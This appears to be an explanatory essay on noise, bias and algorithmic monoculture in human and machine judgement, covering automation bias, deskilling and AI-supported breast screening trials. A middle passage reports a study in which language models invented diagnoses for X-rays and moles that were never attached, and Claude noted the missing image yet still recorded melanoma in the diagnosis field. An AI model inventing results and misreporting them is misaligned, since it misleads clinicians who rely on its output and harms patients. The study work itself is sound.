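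These figures are a rough guide to the noise term in the formula, because the median difference between two judges is about 0.95 standard deviations if their judgements follow a bell curve. The audit could not measure the bias term, because nobody knew the right premium for the invented customers. All 48 underwriters might have charged too little. Without knowing the bias, nobody can calculate whether a program would have done better.

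The book has other weaknesses as evidence for machines. It doesn't name the insurer, so outsiders can't check the figures. The underwriters priced the cases separately, whereas at work they might have asked a colleague about a difficult one. Squared error treats a premium £1,000 too high as being as bad as one £1,000 too low, but the first may lose a customer and the second may lose money on every claim. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves mostly recommend what they call decision hygiene, such as breaking a judgement into parts and collecting independent opinions before anyone discusses the case.

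### Two people against one machine

Averaging independent opinions reduces noise but not bias. With two loan officers, averaging halves the squared noise from 36 to 18, so the mean squared error is 4 + 18 = 22. The program's is 25, which makes it more accurate than one officer, at 4 + 36 = 40, but less accurate than the average of two.

The result changes if the officers tend to be wrong about the same borrowers. If r is the correlation between their deviations, then:

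noise² of the average of two = noise² × (1 + r) / 2

| Who estimates | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| The program | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Two independent officers, averaged | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Two officers with r = 0.3, averaged | 4 | 23.4 | 27.4 |
| Three officers with r = 0.3, averaged | 4 | 19.2 | 23.2 |

Two officers beat the program only if r is below about 0.17. Adding more officers helps, but with diminishing returns, because the error they share never averages out. If r is above about 0.58, no number of officers can beat the program.

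Human judges probably share some errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. An employer that averaged the ratings of ten such managers would get more consistent ratings with the same prejudice. A noise audit wouldn't reveal the prejudice, because the managers would agree with one another.

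### One judge for everyone

Noise sometimes helps the person whose case is being judged. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, and a borrower's true risk is 8%. The program estimates 13% and refuses every time. The officers' estimates centre on 10%, so about half of them would approve the loan, and a refused borrower could try again. Noise harms a safer borrower whose true risk is 4%. The program estimates 9% and always approves, while about a quarter of the officers would refuse.

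Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, so none would notice the change in its own figures.

Computer scientists call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can also make decisions worse for the firms. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

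An invented example, worked out with a standard model of imperfect rankings (the Mallows model), shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
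| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had used their own recruiters. The firm that hires second takes the next name on a list its rival has already used, whereas a fresh ranking would add new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under their conditions, the committee should make one appointment and then rank the remaining candidates afresh on another day.

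The loss in this example is under half of one per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. At 64%, both firms would be better off sharing it. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later showed that this kind of loss is limited. If every source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, firms that choose their advice selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total value. The guarantee weakens when the advice is systematically biased.

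Raghavan has since joined the philosopher Brian Hedden in defending monoculture against some of its critics. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however firms choose. On this view, the jump from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 comes from assuming that lenders approve everyone who passes a fixed cut-off. If each lender had only a fixed sum to lend, a shared model would change who goes without a loan but not how many do. Hedden and Raghavan think this is roughly how lending works, but it seems to describe small lenders better than large banks, which can usually raise more money if they see more good borrowers.

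Their defence works best for a shared algorithm that combines many judges. In their simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of every firm's separate estimate. Firms that used only their own estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. Averaging the firms' estimates brings the same gain as averaging the loan officers' judgements, on a larger scale, but somebody still has to produce the separate estimates.

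They take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If every lender refuses a certain kind of borrower, nobody finds out whether such borrowers would have repaid. With five different models, one lender might lend to one.

### Measuring monoculture

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied real job applications that the company pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Its algorithms judge applicants by how they play online games. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. On average, the algorithms recommended against 42% of applications, so about 3% of these people would have got four negative recommendations if each decision had been independent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. In a simulation, applicants needed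 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared supplier because the experimenters designed the made-up applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and every company should reject an unsuitable one. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were.

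Using models from different suppliers may not restore independence between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models from many companies on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. In a simulated job market, however, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, so the extra accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

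Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They tested each model before and after the later stages of training, which turn a program that continues text into a useful assistant. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected was 5.6% before these stages and 17.3% after them. If each model had tossed a coin for every applicant, the share would have been about 1%.

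Part of this rise is good, because the later training made the models pay more attention to qualifications, and some applicants were the weaker of the pair. But Bone and colleagues also varied the graduation date on otherwise identical profiles, and 20.1% of the older applicants were rejected by at least nine models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant who suspects that one employer's software is prejudiced would gain little by applying to a company that uses different software.

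### Are language models consistent?

The examples so far assume a machine with no noise, which is true of a fixed formula but not of a language model that chooses its words partly at random. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, ten times each. For the typical configuration, the most common answer made up 63% to 84% of its replies, depending on the question. The models answered on five- or seven-point scales, so some of the other replies may have been only one point away from the most common answer.

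Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges of other models' answers. At a temperature of 1, their verdicts flipped in 13.3% and 13.9% of trials. At zero, which should in principle remove the randomness, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%, probably because of tiny rounding differences and the way the provider's computers process requests in batches.

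Different wording doesn't always mean a different judgement. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models repeated their wording in only 11% to 26% of runs, even at a low temperature, but the meaning stayed close, with a similarity score of 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. Larger and newer models may be steadier, but a hospital has to check. The usual tests don't help much because, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out, a single run can show whether a clinical program was right but not whether it is consistent.

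Running a model several times and averaging the answers is an easy way to reduce noise. If a model has a bias of 5 and noise of 3, its mean squared error is 25 + 9 = 34. Averaging nine independent runs cuts this to 25 + 1 = 26. More runs can't bring it below 25, because every run has the same bias.

Running a model repeatedly on the same case also can't show how its answer depends on details that shouldn't matter. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. The recommendations often changed when the researchers kept the symptoms the same but changed the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income or housing. Each model might still have given fairly consistent answers to any one version of a case.

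At Carnegie Mellon University, Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, left out the medical evidence altogether. His study builds on *MIRAGE* (2026), which had found that models would describe images nobody had given them. The test worked as follows:

1. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole, but attached no image.
2. In most versions the question began with a description of the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". The descriptions varied in age, sex and race, and one version had none.
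3. He ran every combination 100 times, which produced 11,700 responses.
4. He compared the diagnoses for each description with those for the version without one.

According to the university's own account, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of responses and declined to give one in the rest. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient and image, while Gemini almost never did. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of responses to 32-year-old Black patients who asked about an X-ray. Claude always declined to diagnose a mole when the question included no description of the patient, but when the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it answered melanoma, a skin cancer, in 94 of 100 runs.

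Claude's result also depended on one word. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. GPT-5.4 barely changed. It gave its most common diagnosis for another type of patient 62% of the time with one word and 65% with the other. A hospital that tested only one wording could badly misjudge how reliable Claude was.

The prompt encouraged these mistakes by telling the models to expect one image and asking for a diagnosis in a fixed format, though they could leave the diagnosis blank. Melanoma is more common among older white people, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans, so Vohra's results don't show whether the models had learned prejudice or accurate disease rates. Neither would justify diagnosing a mole without a picture of it.

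In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a suspected cancer. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, since 94 of the 100 runs gave melanoma.

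## Can people supervise machines that are faster than they are?

A doctor who opened the file would probably have noticed that Claude had diagnosed melanoma without a photograph. Human review is the usual compromise between letting machines decide and keeping decisions with people. Its safety depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Long before language models existed, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people are good at this.

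### Bainbridge's ironies

Automatic controls had already taken over much of the routine work in factories and aircraft cockpits when Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

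Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

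Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. The operator also starts without a feel for what the plant has been doing, which manual operators used to get by arriving up to half an hour before their shift. The machine usually needs help when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that the next generation would not have them.

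A computer can apply a fully specified set of rules faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to assess its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

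Human fatigue is a weaker reason for machines to take over if people must still supervise them. A hospital that buys a program because its radiologists lose concentration may then ask them to monitor it, and people lose concentration soonest in work like watching a program that is nearly always right.

Bainbridge's argument has limits. The half-hour figure comes from laboratory watching tasks, whereas the CO-OPS trial found no sign of lapses within batches of about 30 mammograms, where the readers made each judgement themselves. People can also supervise a machine when its answer is easier to check than to find. Someone in Flint who could not have predicted which water pipes were defective could check the program's prediction by digging up the pipe.

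### When the machine is wrong

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can cause. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

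A much-cited experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment shows how readers respond to a wrong suggestion but not how often they would see one in practice.

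Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis, worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

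But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the 28 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level measured without AI. According to the same review, people defer more as the advice becomes harder to check.

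Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have grown complacent, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right.

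Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, in 54% of later scans within 30 days the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. This suggests that some of the overrides were mistakes, although treatment may have dissolved some of the clots by then.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, from synergy, in which they do better than either does alone. Augmentation is a good reason to give a doctor a machine. But if the hospital could use the machine alone, it needs synergy to justify keeping the doctor on grounds of accuracy.

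One meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Pairs of a person and a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical pair did better than about 41% of the better partner's solo results, where 50% would be a tie. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Pairs also tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the machine was.

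Newer models haven't changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. By late October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments can't show whether the person added anything.

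Pairs of a person and an AI did better in experiments where each handled a different part of the task. This supports dividing the work rather than having one check the other, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because the experimenter picks the better partner after seeing the scores, and in a small experiment that partner has probably been a bit lucky. In trials with doctors, however, the gap is often too wide for this luck to explain.

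Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

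The doctors typed their own questions, and most used chatbots less than once a month. The researchers had refined their prompt before they tested the model alone. In that test it gave only 18 answers, three for each case, so its advantage over doctors working without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points.

Later trials have found bigger gains for doctors, but the model alone still scores highest. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* repeated the design in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a course on AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants on difficult kidney cases with GPT-5. They also report results from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues of two ways of working with an AI. *RareLens*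 (2026) tested a model for rare diseases and measured success across the whole process of care.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
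| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The trials scored different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. They also used written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

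Choosing a treatment may also suit people better than diagnosis does. Andrew Parsons, who worked on Goh's trial, gives an example in CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*. Two 68-year-old men have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is the more immediate threat, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Both decisions are right. Goh and colleagues later tested decisions about patient care, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it but took longer, and didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Such a trial can score only what its graders agreed to count, which may not include a patient's dread of waiting.

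### Why a careful doctor can lower the score

The trial *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) helps to explain the pattern. With a language model's help, the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor and the model disagreed, the doctors switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right.

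So when the doctor and the model disagreed, the final answer was right a little under 65% of the time, whichever of them was right. If the model is right in half of these disagreements, the doctor's review gives better results than always taking the model's answer. If the model is right in 80% of them, the review gives worse results, even though the doctor checks just as carefully. Better models would therefore make the review harmful unless the doctor also got better at recognising the model's mistakes.

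Supporting citations made the doctors more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without. At those rates, a citation improves the final answer if the model is right in more than 57% of its disagreements with the doctors.

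Reviewers can also be too stubborn. The kidney doctors in Bentegeac's trial gave their own answers before seeing GPT-5's. Only one of their 69 initially right answers became wrong. In another 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. The doctors therefore finished with 153 right answers out of 247, while taking GPT-5's answer every time would have given at least 178. Answering first seems to have protected them from automation bias, but they ignored about half of the good advice.

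### Losing the skill

Bainbridge also worried about deskilling, the loss of an ability through leaving the task to a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

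Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its arrival with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less when the software is on, which could explain how they lose the habit of searching.

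The study can't show that the software caused the drop, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, and doctors with 74% more work may have been hurried or tired. The study had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period.

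The examinations done with the software on also give reason for caution. A randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who had kept their skill should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients when using it. They found them in only 25.3%. Either the doctors had got worse even with help, or the patients and working conditions had changed. The software looks useful if that rate is compared with the 22.4% found without it in the same period, but not if it is compared with the 28.4% found before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of such software may exaggerate its benefit if doctors in the unaided group have already come to rely on it.

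*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the software and was 36.3% afterwards, which wasn't significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

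The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. But the software never helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may not have come to rely on it. The results are also too uncertain to rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23% in the experienced group.

A lasting drop in skill would matter wherever people keep the difficult cases. In the hypothetical clinic that left 300 hard cases to its staff, dividing the work stopped helping once the staff's error rate passed about 10.3%.

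### How many seconds a reviewer has

The workload sets a limit on how carefully anyone can check:

seconds per case = hours of review × 3,600 ÷ number of cases

A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on nothing else has 25,200 seconds.

| Cases per reviewer per day | Seconds per case |
|---|---|
| 50 | 504 |
| 162 | 156 |
| 420 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |

Doctors in Goh's trial took a median of 565 seconds per case without GPT-4 and 519 with it. At those speeds, a hospital with 1,000 such cases a day would need 23 doctors without the model and 21 to review its answers. Reviewing a case as thoroughly as judging it therefore takes almost as long. Those cases were difficult, and a clearly normal mammogram needs far less time, but doctors who use a model save time mostly by checking less.

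At 25 seconds per case, one reviewer could check 1,000 cases in about seven hours. If the machine is wrong in 1% of them, a mistake appears about every 42 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching effectively. At 2.5 seconds per case, the reviewer has time to read the machine's conclusion but not the case. Over-reliance is also a worry with Maven, the American military's targeting software, where waiting for a careful review can itself cause harm.

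Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds call for a reliable automatic response rather than a human supervisor, whatever the response costs. If engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

### Can training and practice protect the supervisor?

Defenders of human oversight reply that bad design causes these problems. Bainbridge herself suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

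The colonoscopy studies give mixed support for regular unaided practice. At a Japanese centre that put detection software in half of its examination rooms, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection over three years in examinations without the software, and the best doctors improved. But the Polish doctors also did 47% of their examinations unaided after the software arrived, and their detection rate fell, so unaided practice alone can't explain the difference. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the Japanese team included developers of the software.

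*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without the software. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than tiny growths, so the two groups of patients may have differed in some way the matching missed.

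Warnings can help a reviewer who has little time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which showed how three other language models rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial supports using machines to direct human attention, but the warning fails if the other models make the same mistake. Urging doctors to think again may not be enough. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which a technique for making medical students reconsider their diagnoses didn't reduce their errors.

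In the time it takes to glance at 1,000 cases for 25 seconds each, the reviewer could choose 48 at random and give each the 519 seconds that Goh's doctors took. If the reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's, this also provides unaided practice and avoids automation bias. With an error rate of 1%, a single day's sample would contain no mistakes about 62% of the time, so it would be too small to show much about how well the machine was working. A month of 20 working days would give 960 cases and about 10 mistakes, enough to notice if the error rate had tripled.

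Sampling does much less for the individual patient. The machine makes an average of 10 mistakes a day, and the reviewer would see one about every second day. The other 952 patients would get the machine's answer without anyone looking at their case, like the women whose mammograms Vara's system clears.

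## Medicine: what happened when human readings were removed

Breast screening is the best place to study what happens to patients when no person reads their scans, because screening programmes count their mistakes unusually well. They invite the same women back every few years and can check cancer registries in between, so most cancers that a reader misses are eventually found. Researchers have measured the effects of having software do many of the second readings, and have begun to measure the effects of having it do both readings.

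### How screening keeps score

In Europe's double-reading system, a further discussion, called consensus or arbitration, settles doubtful scans. If a scan looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so a good programme finds many cancers with few recalls.

Neither number measures the cancers that everybody missed. Those appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening. Some weren't visible at the time, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. Interval cancers are rare, so comparing two ways of reading by their interval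 cancers takes a very large trial and at least two years of follow-up.

Many trials of screening software test for non-inferiority. The researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. Superiority is harder to show because the data must also rule out the two methods being equally good.

### MASAI: one reader for most scans

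MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group worked:

1. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10.
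3. From a score of 8 upwards, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists had instructions to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading.
4. Radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

This is close to a deferral rule, except that the program determines how many people look at a scan and never makes the final decision on a case alone. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

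Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. They recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for interval cancers followed in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided that a ratio of up to 1.20 would be acceptable, and the upper end of the interval was just below that, so the AI narrowly passed the test of non-inferiority.

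The trial didn't show that AI-supported screening was superior. A ratio of 1, meaning no difference, lies well inside the range, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces" cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, which is the best single estimate but rests on 82 interval cancers against 93. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the uncertainty in absolute terms, which works out to between 70 fewer and 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial was too small to show superiority.

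They also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But sensitivity depends on the total number of known cancers, which was 420 in the AI group (338 found at screening and 82 between screenings) and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number. Chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The AI group's radiologists presumably found some of the extra cancers a screening round early, which is the hoped-for benefit. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Finding those also raises sensitivity, but it leads to treatment the women didn't need.

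Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of non-invasive cancer was no more common in the AI group. The next screening round should help to settle the matter, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group if AI brought diagnoses forward.

MASAI is strong evidence that a programme with experienced radiologists can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers. It can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of the marks that helped the remaining reader. The gain in detection may also be unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million screens. The studies were mostly simulations on old scans and included an early part of MASAI. On average,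 screening with AI found as many cancers as conventional reading, but not more.

### AITIC: no reader for two-thirds of scans

AITIC, a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, went further and removed human readers from the low-risk scans. It used the same program as MASAI. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the scans of 31,301 women went through two procedures in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the program reported as normal any scan it classed as low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

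| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Each woman in one group | Every scan read both ways |
| Fewest people who see a scan under the AI strategy | 1 | 0 |
| Reduction in reading | 44% | 63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Recall rate, without and with AI | 1.9% and 2.1% | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 1.76 and 1.55 | No separate rates |

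The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers, but its recall rate was 14.8% higher and failed the test of non-inferiority. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed, but the trial's abstract contradicts this. Seven more women in every 1,000 went back for tests, and one of the seven had a cancer that ordinary reading would have missed. Many women would accept the extra recalls for that benefit. The increases in detection and recall came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both stayed about the same while the amount of reading fell by 65.5%.

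Because two radiologists also read every scan that the program cleared, the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. Those counts imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the published detection rates imply about 30 more, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. If all 11 missed cancers were among the roughly 19,900 women whose scans the program cleared, it missed about one cancer for every 1,800 of those women.

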